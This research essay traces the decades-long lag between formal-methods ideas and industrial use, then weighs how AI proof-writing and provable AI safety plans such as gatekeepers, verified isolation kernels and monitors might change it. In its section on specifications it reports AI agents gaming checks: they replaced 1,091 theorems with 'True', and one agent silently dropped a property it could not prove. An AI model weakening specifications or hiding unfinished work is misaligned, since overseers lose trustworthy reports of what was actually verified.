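| Type inference for variables (C#) | 1978 | Unknown | 2007 | 2007 | 2007 to 2018 in popular typed languages | Unknown | Unknown (29 years from idea to first use) |
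| seL4 | Late 1970s | 2009 | 2024, or by 2020 in defence | 2020 or 2021 | Not yet | About 30 years | 15 years, or at most 11 |
| HACL* | 1969 | 2017 | 2017 | Unknown | Unknown | 48 years | Under 1 year |
| Fiat Cryptography | 1976 | 2017 | 2018 | Unknown | Unknown | 41 years | Under 1 year |
| CompCert | 1984 | 2006 | 2017 | By 2016 | Not yet | 22 years | 11 years |

The idea dates in the last four rows are the least certain, because each project combined several older ideas. They refer to the UCLA kernel project, Hoare's paper, the Cousots' interval analysis and the start of work on Coq, and other choices could move them by a decade or more. The later dates are more certain, although NIO's 2024 car runs kernel code that the seL4 proofs do not cover.

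### Which wait was longest?

In each period, people still lacked theory, computing power, a usable tool, a customer, or a certificate or standard. They often lacked several at once, so the figures below are judgements about the main obstacle.

| Case | Longest wait | Next longest |
|---|---|---|
| Astrée | A usable tool, 26 years (1977 to 2003) | A customer, 1 year |
| Model checking in processor design | Customers, support and standards, about 13 years (1990 to the early 2000s) | A tool with enough capacity, 9 years (1981 to 1990) |
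| Type inference in C# | Theory that copes with subtyping, 19 years (1978 to 1997) | Language designers who wanted it, 10 years |
| Type inference in C++ | Standards and compatibility, 27 years (1984 to 2011) | A working compiler, 6 years |
| seL4 | Proof tools, about 30 years | A customer able to build on it, about 12 years |
| HACL* and Fiat Cryptography | Proof tools, 48 and 41 years | A customer, under 1 year |
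| CompCert | Proof tools, 22 years | Customers and certification, 11 years (nuclear) or 20 years (aviation) |

Computing power does not appear in the table because it was rarely the only thing missing. Woodcock, Larsen and colleagues estimate in *Formal Methods* that desktop computers became perhaps 10,000 times more powerful over two decades, or 100 times per decade. Astrée needed 80 minutes to analyse the A340's program in 2003. At that rate, a computer from 1993 would have needed five or six days, and one from 1983 about 18 months, if the program had fitted into its memory. Five days would have been tolerable, since the commercial analyser that Cousot tried on the same program took three and a half days. Slow computers could therefore have delayed Astrée until about 1990, but they do not explain the delay in the decade after that.

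Model checking improved more from a better algorithm than from faster computers. A checker that lists states one by one can handle one more bit of memory in the design each time computing power doubles, so a 10,000-fold increase adds about 13 bits. Two decades of faster computers alone would have taken the model checker COSPAN from about 20 bits to about 33, far fewer than binary decision diagrams allowed.

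*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) lists what made seL4 and CompCert possible: faster processors, more automation, better infrastructure, specialised logics, and the decision to develop code and proof together instead of verifying finished code. The last was a choice of method, so in principle people could have made it decades earlier.

Type inference in C# is the only case where the longest wait was for theory, and even that is doubtful, because Stroustrup's compiler could already infer some types in 1984. Language designers may not have wanted the feature for most of the 29 years.

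### Were the tools good enough?

The dates suggest that the tools were not ready for many years, and surveys of people who use formal methods mostly agree. Woodcock and colleagues surveyed 62 industrial projects in 2007 and 2008, with answers from people who had worked on the project in 56 cases. The share of projects using model checking rose from 13% in the 1990s to 51% in the following decade, while the use of proof did not change significantly. (An earlier draft, based on 54 projects, gave somewhat different shares.) We would expect this pattern if tools were the main obstacle, because model checkers had improved a great deal and were mostly automatic, while proof still needed experts.

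Gleirscher and Marmsoler (2020), in *Formal methods in dependable systems engineering*, surveyed 216 people between 2017 and 2019 with an online questionnaire advertised in professional groups and on mailing lists. They estimate that only 1% to 2% of the people they reached replied, so the respondents were probably unusually interested in the subject. Most respondents thought scalability, or whether a method works on large systems, would be the toughest challenge. Those with more than three years of experience rated it as tough significantly more often than those with less.

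A tool can also be powerful enough and still be unusable because nobody maintains it. *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, 2020) collected answers from 130 of the 170 prominent specialists invited. When asked what limits adoption in industry, 66.9% chose the answer that academic tools have limitations and lack professional maintenance. The specialists disagreed about who should fix this. While 36.2% wanted researchers to build only prototypes and leave the rest to industry, 38.5% wanted universities to invest in usable tools. In many comments, specialists complained that researchers get little credit or funding for maintaining software. Astrée took five years to get from first use to a supported product, and COSPAN took nine.

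Poor tools do not explain the delays in adopting seL4 and CompCert after both had shown what they could do. Tools' limitations may also matter less to people who have learned to work around them. For *Reality Check on Formal Methods in Industry* (2025), Chiari, Camilli and colleagues interviewed seven practitioners at companies that use Dezyne, a commercial tool that model-checks designs for embedded software and generates code from them. The interviewees said they could deal with scalability by splitting a system into components, though complex algorithms remained hard to express. But the sample was tiny, all the interviewees worked for companies that had adopted the tool, and one co-author works for the firm that sells it.

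### Did buyers need a costly failure?

Expensive failures preceded two of the adoptions. The loss of Ariane 5 in 1996 led to PolySpace, and the Pentium bug of 1994 probably sped up Intel's work on verifying arithmetic. No comparable failure seems to have prompted the use of seL4, HACL* or type inference. Airbus was worried about the cost of testing the A380's software, which had not failed.

Rising test costs can be enough to make a company try formal methods, even without an accident. In 1986 the chip company Inmos began designing the T800, a processor with a built-in floating-point unit. The conventional design was going to need months of testing, so a second effort began alongside it, using formal specification and proof. Woodcock and colleagues report that the formal version was finished at least three months sooner, when each month of delay would have cost an estimated $1 million.

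The evidence that formal methods saved money was much thinner than the evidence that they improved quality. In the survey of 62 projects, 92% reported better quality and none reported worse. Costs fell in 37% of projects and rose in 7%, while the other 56% reported no effect or had no data. For time, 35% reported savings, 12% reported delays and 53% reported neither. After reviewing previous surveys in an earlier draft, Woodcock and colleagues concluded that few writers thought anyone had made a convincing business case.

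Most of Garavel's specialists (56.2%) blamed companies, saying that many pay too little attention to software quality and security, while only 26.9% thought formal methods cost too much for no perceived immediate benefit. Yet just 15.4% said that the methods pay off immediately, and most expected a return only in the medium or long term. A manager with a release due this year could agree with the specialists and still reasonably decide to wait. Pressure from regulators might change that decision, but it was a minor motive among Gleirscher and Marmsoler's respondents, whose main motive was private interest.

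### Were skills scarce?

Lack of training was the most common answer in Garavel's survey, chosen by 71.5%. The respondents are formal methods specialists, so they may be inclined to think that others should study the subject more. In Woodcock's sample, a third of the projects gave no training and only 5% gave a considerable amount. Some teams evidently managed with little training, but teams that gave up for lack of skill would rarely appear in the sample.

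The avionics company Rockwell Collins measured how quickly skill in formal methods can develop. In 1993 and 1994, its engineers and outside experts used a theorem prover to check the AAMP5 processor's microcode, the built-in program that carries out each instruction. Miller reports in *Lessons From Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods* that they spent 3,390 hours and completed proofs for 11 instructions, or 308 hours per instruction. When they repeated the exercise on another processor, the AAMP-FV, the time fell to about 38 hours per instruction.

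Better skills account for only part of this fall. The AAMP-FV was a simpler chip, designed to be easy to verify, and the team spread the fixed part of its work over 57 instructions instead of 11. On the AAMP5, two thirds of the hours had gone into writing mathematical descriptions, which covered far more instructions than the 11 the team proved. Still, reusing libraries and proof strategies helped, and the AAMP-FV's designers had learned enough to write the specifications themselves, so no outside expert had to study the design first. Miller concluded that developers can master the tools more easily than verification experts can master a complex product.

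Later, the company used a model checker on the software that decides which information appears on which cockpit display. The engineers checked 563 properties and found 98 errors in early versions. At first, they had to do a lot of manual work to translate the design into the checker's language. Once the translation was automatic and took only minutes, the engineers wrote their own properties, and by the end they reran the checks after every design change.

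A shortage of skills therefore matters most when the tool leaves the difficult work to its user. Building a system on the bare seL4 kernel, for example, required people who already knew it well. For Rockwell Collins's display software, automation removed much of the problem, so a shortage of skills can be partly due to a lack of tools.

### Successes under other names

Miller thinks industry has adopted formal methods more widely than people notice, partly because companies have little reason to publicise them and partly because successful techniques acquire new names, such as "model-based development". A respondent in Garavel's survey also said that a successful tool is "usually renamed to something else". Few programmers who write `var`, for example, think of type inference as a formal method.

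Renaming cannot have delayed any of the cases in the table, because their dates follow particular techniques, whatever people called them. It can make adoption look slower in a survey that asks people whether they use "formal methods". The size of the effect depends on the definition, which even the specialists disagreed about. Garavel and colleagues found four meanings in the comments, from any use of mathematics in computer science to fully mathematical methods based on proof. Formal methods have long been routine if type checking counts, but successes remain isolated if only complete proof counts.

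### The missing failures

Every case in the table ended in use, so the table cannot show how likely a formal method is to be adopted. Before its work on microcode, Rockwell Collins had tried to specify a small piece of system software in a formal language called RAISE. According to Woodcock and colleagues, the attempt failed because the language seemed too complex, required substantial training, and had tools only for checking syntax and types. Histories of formal methods rarely cover such attempts, and nobody knows how many there have been.

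The explanations are also hard to test without failed projects for comparison. If every success had good tools, motivated buyers and skilled staff, these may be necessary, but we can't tell whether they are enough without looking for projects that had all three and still failed. The early tools may also look better than they were, because the dates come from the tools that worked.

The surveys have the same weakness. In Woodcock's sample, 75% of respondents said they would use a similar method again and the other 25% said they possibly would, which suggests that disappointed users did not answer. A much longer list of successes would not solve this. In *Formal Methods in Industry*, ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues (2024) describe applications from railways to cloud computing and conclude that industry uses formal methods widely, though they also say that most software projects lack the discipline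 of other branches of engineering. They are advocates who chose examples from their own areas of expertise, and two work for companies whose use of formal methods they describe, Amazon Web Services and the chip-equipment maker ASML.

### Is the gap closing?

Huisman, Gurov and Malkis (2020), in *Formal Methods*, see many success stories but no real change in everyday software development. They think the gap between research and practice persists, and may even be growing, because industry has moved on to new technologies by the time researchers catch up with the old ones. Their evidence is their own experience and discussions at workshops and conferences. Garavel's specialists were more hopeful, and 68.5% said the gap was narrowing while 20% said it was growing, but these were also opinions.

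*There Was No Formal Methods Winter* (2021), a Computer Things newsletter by Hillel Wayne, who teaches formal methods to programmers, describes slow and steady progress. Wayne says he wrote it largely off the top of his head. He argues that methods for improving software compete on how much correctness they deliver for their cost. Formal methods can deliver the most, but testing and code review have usually been better value. Each improvement in tools makes formal methods slightly more competitive. His main example is Z3, a program from 2006 that automatically solves many of the logical problems that arise in verification. It had little immediate effect on industry because it mainly helped people build other tools, which took years to appear. Wayne expects the use of formal methods to grow considerably but never become widespread.

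Wayne's history is less convincing than his account of costs. He says that industry never lost interest in formal methods because it had none to begin with, and that the first widely known success was the driverless Line 14 of the Paris Métro, completed in 1997. But trains on another Paris line had run on formally verified software since 1989, and in 1990 Inmos and Oxford University shared a national award for their work on the T800 chip. Chip companies were also taking an interest by then.

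The two accounts are still compatible, because the number of projects using formal methods can grow every year while their share of all software stays the same or falls. Wayne mostly describes the number of projects, while Huisman and colleagues describe how far formal methods are from ordinary practice.

Huisman and colleagues also observe that many successes depend on one academic who builds a relationship with a company and adapts a tool to its software. This fits Kurshan at AT&T, the Cousots' group at Airbus, Erbsen at Google and, to some extent, NIO's team. Java's designers, by contrast, could use type inference without the researchers' help because the idea was well understood. When a method needs its inventors on site, the number of first uses is limited by how many of them will spend years with a single customer.

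## How much can AI shorten the wait?

In 2026, AI models wrote proofs in days or weeks that would have taken human experts months or years. This shortens only the time spent writing proofs and code. People still have to decide what to prove, review the result, certify it and choose to rely on it. For seL4 and CompCert, the steps after the proof took longer than the proof itself.

### Work and delay

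Suppose the wait contains W years of work that AI speeds up by a factor of s, and F years of delay that AI does not affect. Then

lag = F + W/s.

Take W = 6 and F = 4, so that the wait without AI is ten years.

| Speedup s | Work, W/s | Delay, F | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no AI) | 6 years | 4 years | 10 years |
| 2 | 3 years | 4 years | 7 years |
| 10 | 0.6 years | 4 years | 4.6 years |
| 100 | 0.06 years | 4 years | 4.06 years |

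Doubling the speed saves three years, but going from a tenfold to a hundredfold speedup saves only about six months. No speedup can bring the lag below four years. At a tenfold speedup, cutting F by one year shortens the lag almost twice as much as going to a hundredfold speedup.

The formula assumes that the work and the delay come one after the other. If a company can start certifying a tool while researchers are still improving it, the lag is shorter than the formula gives. The formula also assumes that AI does not change the delay, F, but AI could shorten it, or lengthen it by producing more for people to check.

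It can also be hard to decide which years belong in W. seL4 took 20 years to get from the start of the project in 2004 to NIO's first seL4 car in 2024. Five of those years went into the design and proof, and NIO spent about three on its product. If AI had made both ten times faster and changed nothing else, the total would have been 12.8 years, and a hundredfold speedup would have saved less than one more year. But Heiser blames the 12 years in between mainly on the difficulty of building anything on a bare microkernel, which is engineering work that AI could also speed up. If half of those 12 years count as work and also go ten times faster, the total falls to 7.4 years.

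### Writing verified code from a specification

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether nine AI models could write programs from formal specifications and prove that the programs meet them. The tasks were in Dafny, Verus (which verifies Rust programs) and Lean (a proof assistant and programming language). On most tasks, the models had five attempts and saw the checker's error messages between attempts. They had no human help with the proofs.

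| Language | Solved by at least one model | Best single model | Arithmetic on very long numbers, at least one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 68% | 48% |
| Verus | 44% | 31% | 5% |
| Lean | 27% | 18% | 13% |

The last column is the closest to the code in HACL*, and the models did much worse there. Dafny's lead probably comes partly from representing the machine more simply. Its ordinary integers have no upper limit, so it would accept the faulty midpoint line from *Programming Pearls* as correct. Verus requires the model to prove that the sum fits in a machine integer.

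These models were from mid-2025, and models were improving quickly. On an older set of 782 Dafny tasks, where the program is already written and the model only has to get it verified, the best score rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% about a year later.

*VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) tested models on proofs about systems software in Rust. GPT-5 solved 56% of the tasks at best. Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released three months after GPT-5, did far better. Its success rate fell only from 92% to 87% on the 460 tasks whose original proofs relied on helper lemmas (smaller results proved along the way). But high scores do not always carry over to harder tasks. One purpose-built proving system solved more than 70% of an earlier Verus benchmark even with older models, but only 20% of *VeruSAGE-Bench* with the small model o4-mini.

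Such purpose-built systems may no longer be necessary. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) gave whole Coq lemmas to Claude Code, a general coding agent (an AI program that edits files, runs tools and retries on its own), and reports that the agent outperformed specialised proof systems.

### Proofs about real software

Typical solutions to Bursuc and colleagues' tasks are self-contained and under 100 lines long. In a real project, a proof depends on thousands of existing definitions and lemmas. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) therefore separately tests the model inside an existing project, where it must repair unfinished proofs without changing the specification.

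Experts had proved a theorem about the seL4 kernel's capabilities in three short steps, but the language models tested in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) failed to prove it, even after several rounds of error messages. The paper picked this theorem to explain why a new method was needed, so the example is weak evidence about how often models fail.

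Compilers have gone better. Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, used Claude Code to prove one stage of CertiCoq, a compiler that researchers have largely verified. This stage gives every intermediate result a name, so it turns f(f(x)) into

`let a = f(x) in f(a)`

The agent produced about 7,800 lines of proof in about 96 hours. Human experts took several months to write the 5,300-line proof of a closely related stage. If "several" means three to six, the agent was roughly 20 to 45 times faster in calendar time.

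That comparison favors the agent, because the human experts had to invent the proof technique and the agent only had to adapt it. The agent stalled when Paraskevopoulou first asked it to finish an abandoned partial proof, but succeeded after she told it to start again and follow the structure of the earlier proof. She chose which cases it should tackle next, explained some steps in plain language, reviewed the results and repaired two commands by hand. She did not record her hours. The agent also left one property unproved, namely that a program which runs forever still does so after this stage.

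The largest result so far is a translation of CompCert's verified core from Coq, now called Rocq, to Lean, which Wang, Chen and colleagues completed in about six weeks (*CompCert4Lean*, 2026). One of them directed many agents running on two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and later GPT-6 Astra. The agents completed all 4,908 proofs on the project's list and wrote about 392,000 lines of Lean. They used a recorded 83.5 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), or 17 million per proof, though most of these were text that the models had already processed. The person directing them sent 1,071 messages, of which 89% were about organising the work and only three gave technical direction.

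The first version of CompCert took about three person-years, roughly 26 times as long as one expert's six weeks. The agents had the advantage of a finished proof to work from, but they also covered a much bigger compiler, with 149,000 lines of Rocq instead of 42,000. Nobody has proved that the two versions correspond, but both produced the same intermediate code for all 18,807 programs in the main comparison.

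Proof is still the slow part of building verified software. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (2026) reports that the coding agent used to develop a new compiler in Lean spent the overwhelming majority of its time searching for proofs. So s is probably much higher for code than for proofs. *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development* (2026) found that a coding agent chose data structures that made its proofs easier, though they were somewhat slower. This could matter to customers like Mozilla, which would not accept slower code.

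The reported gains are larger in mathematics. Leonardo de Moura's *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) says that one mathematician working with an AI agent wrote a 25,000-line machine-checked proof of the Prime Number Theorem in three weeks. An earlier version had taken dozens of people more than a year. Wang and colleagues add that OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, many with proofs that a computer can check.

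These results are more informative about W than about F. Jonathan Bowen points out in his slides *Formal Methods: Whence and Whither?* that mathematics has simple theorems with deep proofs, whereas software has complicated specifications with shallow proofs. A mathematician can check in a minute that the Prime Number Theorem is stated correctly, but checking that a specification describes the right air-traffic system takes far longer.

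### Who checks the specification?

Martin Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects AI to make formal verification mainstream. He argues that for most systems, bugs cost less than the proofs that would prevent them, but that many more systems would be worth verifying if AI made proofs vastly cheaper. It wouldn't matter if the AI made things up, because the checker rejects any invalid proof.

Kleppmann concedes that the difficulty will then move to the specification, because someone has to know that the proved properties are the ones people care about. He still counts this as progress, since writing a specification is much quicker than writing a proof by hand. In *The Coming Need for Formal Specification*, Congdon (2025) responds to him by focusing on specification.

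The main worry is that a checker catches only one kind of bad specification. A false statement has no proof, so people can notice that something is wrong when attempts to prove it fail. For example, when a theorem about fractions lost two of its assumptions in translation, Wang and colleagues' agents found a counterexample and restored the assumptions. But a statement that is too weak is easier to prove, and the checker accepts the proof.

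This happens often when AI writes the statements. The first audit of the CompCert translation found that agents had replaced 1,091 theorem statements with "True", which is trivial to prove, and the project had still compiled. When Paraskevopoulou's agent could not prove a property, it removed the difficult part without telling her, and she noticed only when a later theorem needed it. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated.

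AI can also help with the checking. Wang and colleagues had separate agents compare every translated statement with the original, and they went through 11 broad rounds of review before accepting the definitions. That method needs an original. For new software, someone has to compare the specification with what people want, which is usually not written down in full.

De Moura describes how Claude, with little human guidance, rewrote the widely used compression library zlib in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. AI Engineer (2026) reports that this took about a week and 32,000 lines of proof. The theorem covers only data smaller than 1 gibibyte (about 1.07 billion bytes), a limit the AI chose because it made the proof work. Returning the original is also a weak requirement by itself. A compressor and decompressor that both left their input unchanged would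 meet it, as would a pair that used a format no other program could read. The project also ran zlib's existing tests, which should rule out both possibilities.

De Moura thinks specifications are easier to write than fast programs, and suggests using a slow program that is obviously right as the specification for a fast one. For binary search, the slow program could check each entry from the start of the list until it finds the right one. The AI would then prove that the fast version always gives the same answer. This works well for sorting, searching and compression, but it does not rule out some important problems, such as timing leaks, which HACL* addressed with a separate proof.

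People may also need less training to read specifications than to write them. Bowen's slides describe iFACTS, a British system that gives air traffic controllers electronic flight strips and warnings of conflicts between aircraft. Its engineers wrote the main specification in Z, a notation based on set theory. They trained 75 people, including controllers, to read it with a three-day course and about a week of practice. The 11 people they trained to write it needed about three months of practice. The team proved that its 150,000 lines of code would not cause runtime errors, but decided that proving the code correct against the specification would cost too much. AI could make the most difference to projects like this one, which already have a readable specification and lack only an affordable proof.

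### From code to release

The best evidence about the other delays comes from ordinary software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The table gives the estimated effect of using all three kinds of tool they studied, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

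| Measure | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes proposed for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A 180% rise in commits led to a 30% rise in releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human steps in between, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate that extra AI output is a poor substitute for human effort at those steps, so even unlimited code would increase releases only up to a limit.

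Their figures can also be used to estimate F. Let f be the share of the effort behind a release that AI does not touch. If AI speeds up the rest 17.3 times, and developers make 1.3 times as many releases, then

f + (1 − f)/17.3 = 1/1.3,

which gives f ≈ 0.75. Using 2.8, the figure for commits, gives about 0.64. In the opening example, F was only 40% of the wait, so that example may have been generous to AI. These shares are rough, however. Developers chose for themselves when to adopt the tools, and AI may write more lines than the task requires. Nor did the study look at verified software, where the proof makes up much more of the work.

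A mid-sized software firm that pushed hard for AI had a similar experience. In June 2025, its technology chief asked engineers to double the number of pull requests they completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the firm's developers and found that it came close to the target only in the tenth month. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, then grew with practice. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that engineers later reversed did not rise, so the lighter review had not yet done visible damage.

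The firm paid for unlimited use of AI tools, so most companies would probably gain less. Most of the gain was in code repositories created since 2022, and the firm's older code hardly benefited. This is a bad sign for power grids and water supplies, which often run on old software.

Other data also suggest that people review a smaller share of changes as AI does more of the work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from AI developers and found that people reviewed about 80% of the changes with no trace of AI. For "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Reviewing AI's code can also take longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-written code than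 on human code.

Kleppmann argues that proof could replace this review, since nobody would need to read code that comes with a proof, just as nobody reads the machine code that a compiler produces. The paper that compared ways of building compilers offers some support. It credits formal specifications and proofs with letting the agent work largely on its own under supervision, without human audits of its code. So review may be less of a bottleneck for verified software than for the software in these studies, as long as somebody reviews the specifications.

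### Certificates and upkeep

De Moura says that qualifying software for aircraft, cars and medical devices takes years, and that verified code could cut this to weeks. CompCert's history is evidence against that, since its back end had a machine-checked proof 11 years before the first known certified use. Later products may go faster now that some assessors have accepted such a proof.

AI could even add to this delay. Assessors who accepted CompCert examined a particular chain of tools. The Lean version replaces the proof checker and the software that turns the verified compiler into a running program, and adds an unverified link to the parts of CompCert it reuses. A manufacturer that switched would presumably need new evidence for each of these changes, even if the translation took only six weeks.

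AI probably helps more with upkeep, which worried customers in several earlier cases. One small change to seL4 took its team about a person-year of proof repair. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 24 active hours to improve the Lean version of CompCert while keeping the correctness theorem intact. In tests on 29 programs, code from the improved compiler took 11.7% less time to run than code from the original CompCert. The same experiment on the Rocq version gained 2.3%, but one attempt in each language is too few to show that Lean caused the difference. If agents can keep proofs up to date this quickly, part of what used to be F becomes W. A customer would still need someone to answer for the result when an agent gets stuck. Similarly, AT&T's engineers refused to depend on COSPAN until somebody had committed to maintaining it.

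F can be quite short when there is no outside assessor. Mozilla shipped the first algorithm from HACL* about eight months after the first paper. The proof was already finished, so a faster prover would have saved little of that time.

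## Could by-products of provable AI safety research arrive in time?

Some by-products could arrive in time, but probably not the most ambitious ones. Verified software that could help isolate AI systems already exists, and by about 2029 a product might rely on software that AI wrote and proved correct. Guarantees about how an AI affects the physical world are still a research plan. If they mature at the pace of past software technologies, they will arrive between 2035 and 2047. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, while the median expert in a recent survey expects general AI around 2050.

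### What the researchers want to build

Tegmark and Omohundro want computers to run only programs that have a proof of safety. They build on proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in his 1998 thesis. The program comes with a proof that it meets a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. People could therefore use programs from an AI they do not trust.

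In their plan, AI discovers useful algorithms and rewrites them as proof-carrying code. Industry then adopts a global standard under which powerful chips and operating systems run only such code. The finished systems would generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify. One of their examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, orders the DNA from a laboratory and spreads the virus with drones. The design software, the chips it runs on, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the group would have to get past every check.

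This works only if nearly all makers of such equipment take part, because otherwise the group could buy a synthesiser that checks nothing. The plan therefore needs routine use, which is usually the last of the five dates to arrive.

Dalrymple and colleagues leave more room for neural networks and for uncertainty. Their guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm. For example, the developer of an AI that runs a power grid might have to show that the AI causes a blackout less than once in a thousand years, in every situation the world model allows. The world model should cover every effect that matters to the specification and overestimate the danger where knowledge is uncertain. The model may still be wrong, so they also want a monitor for signs of error and a trustworthy backup controller that can take over, since switching the AI off is not always safe, as with a self-driving car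 at speed.

### A change of plan

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds high-risk research, has put £59 million into a programme of this kind. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) described the original goal as a "gatekeeper", a system that models what an AI agent would do to the world and keeps the agent within agreed limits. By the end of the programme, an AI with such limits was meant to beat existing methods at a task like balancing an electricity grid.

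Dalrymple also hoped to make caution more attractive to countries and companies racing to build AI. In his model, restricting AI to verified systems means receiving only a share α₀ of its economic value for T years, and all of it afterwards. If γ is the yearly discount on future value, the share of the total that remains is

α = α₀(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ.

He uses an interest rate of 5.33%, so γ = 1/1.0533. Three cases in his figure give the following results.

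| Case | T | α₀ | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people see the research now | 30 years | 3% | 23% |
| How they would see it after a successful programme | 13 years | 6% | 54% |
| What would then be true | 10 years | 17% | 66% |

Only the 66% is Dalrymple's own result, and the other two values of α follow from the formula. The waiting time affects α far more than the yearly sacrifice does. In the last case, cutting α₀ from 17% to 6% would lower α only to 62%, but extending the wait to 30 years would lower it to 34%.

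With a 30-year wait, neither side in Dalrymple's model wants restraint. With a wait of 10 or 13 years, each side would accept restraint if it expected the other to do the same. With a wait of roughly 14 to 25 years, both would gain from restraint, but each would do better by breaking the agreement. Redwine and Riddle's average of 17 years falls in that range. Dalrymple does not derive his 10, 13 or 30 years from past projects, so his model shows why a short wait would be valuable but is not evidence that the wait will be short.

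ARIA had planned to give £18 million, almost a third of the programme's budget, to one organisation that would use frontier AI inside a secure facility to produce narrower AI with mathematical guarantees. It cancelled the award shortly before applications closed and moved the money to tools for writing and checking proofs. In an interview for ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and that he now thought many of the abilities he had wanted to fund would soon appear anyway.

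In 2026 the agency also dropped its next round of funding for uses in physical systems and made cybersecurity the priority. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* attributes the change to AI progress, which had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Nora Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became technical adviser.

In *Safeguarded AI*, published in May 2026, Ammann sets out the new plan. She considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, and wants to make society more resilient instead, starting with secure software. The programme's first goal is now what had been a fallback benefit. The programme ends in 2027, and she expects the most important applications to come later, from other people. Her plan leaves open who will maintain the tools by then.

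### Who expects by-products, and when?

Supporters and doubters agree more about the by-products than about the main goal. Dalrymple and colleagues think quick partial successes are plausible, such as provable cybersecurity, remote off-switches, verified sensors, and geofencing, which keeps a device inside a permitted area. Tegmark and Omohundro expect immediate safety gains from requiring AI to write proof-carrying code.

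The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, is "broadly a fan" of using AI to write verified software. But he says this can't substitute for work on AI safety, and thinks verified tools could not compete with generally capable AI. This is a strong argument against building only verified tools, but it doesn't count against the fallback argument, which requires only that the tools be useful alongside other safety work.

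None of these proposals gives dates for the individual by-products. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in 2023 that their approach would "soon" be feasible. Dalrymple came closest to a date, saying that ARIA's research could open up new ways to make AI safe in 3 to 10 years (2027 to 2034, counting from 2024). He also wanted to convince scientists that defences against rogue AI could be good enough in less than 15 years (before 2039). He gave no calculation for either figure. A better estimate has to start from how far each by-product has already progressed.

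### Components that already exist

AI companies could start using verified components now. A verified kernel could separate programs that handle a company's AI models from programs that deal with the outside world, and verified cryptography could protect the connections between machines. One verified kernel, seL4, has had its proof since 2009. The remaining work is engineering and extending the proofs to machines with many processor cores. The carmaker NIO took about three years to go from a prototype on seL4 to mass production.

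Isolation is also limited because a kernel can only enforce which channels an AI may use. If a company lets an AI email customers, even a perfect kernel will deliver a manipulative email as reliably as an honest one.

### Software that AI writes and proves

A firewall, which decides what network traffic to let through, is a good candidate for the first verified product written by AI. Dalrymple called this his leading idea for showing the toolkit's worth when he spoke to ARIA. Operators of power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to connect their sites with dedicated wires, but now often use the internet, which attackers can reach. Dalrymple expects quicker feedback from information technology than from other fields, and thinks shorter timelines make it more urgent to have an effect soon.

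A first specification for such a firewall might be that, for every packet of data p,

forwarded(p) → authentic(p) ∧ permitted(p).

The specification requires the firewall to forward only data that comes from a holder of the right key and that the operator's rules allow. A firewall that blocked everything would meet this requirement, but the two sites could no longer communicate. The specification must therefore also require the firewall to forward all such data as long as traffic stays below a stated rate.

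The proof would not help if an attacker obtained or guessed the key. Tegmark and Omohundro mention that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was eight zeros, which would have opened even a lock with a perfect proof.

The tools for this by-product are already quite far along. AI agents completed a Lean version of CompCert's verified core in 2026, although they had an existing proof to follow. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* now invites teams to build production-quality, security-critical components with machine-checked proofs in eight-week sprints. A separate team will attack each finished component.

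Installing the software may take longer than writing it. A company can replace its own software in a few weeks, but a verified firewall protects a water system only after the operator has bought it, tested it with old equipment and installed it at every site. Ammann lists getting verified software into real operations among the problems she has not yet solved.

### Neural networks that control machines

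A neural network might run a power grid better than today's software, but operators would want to know that it can never cause a blackout. The following example shows how a proof could work without anyone understanding the network.

Let x be how far a grid's frequency has drifted from its target, on a scale where a drift of 1 in either direction causes a blackout. Without any correction the drift grows by 10% every second, and changes in demand add a disturbance d of at most 0.1 in either direction. The network observes x and applies a correction N(x), so that

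next x = 1.1x + N(x) + d, with |d| ≤ 0.1.

Suppose an analysis shows that, for every x between −1 and 1, the network's correction is within 0.2 of −0.6x. Then

|next x| ≤ 0.5|x| + 0.2 + 0.1 ≤ 0.8.

A grid that starts within its limits therefore stays within them. The proof uses the same kind of induction that bounded the loop counter in abstract interpretation. The drift also shrinks whenever it is larger than 0.6. A quantity that must keep shrinking until the system settles is called a Lyapunov function, and engineers have long used them to prove that machines are stable.

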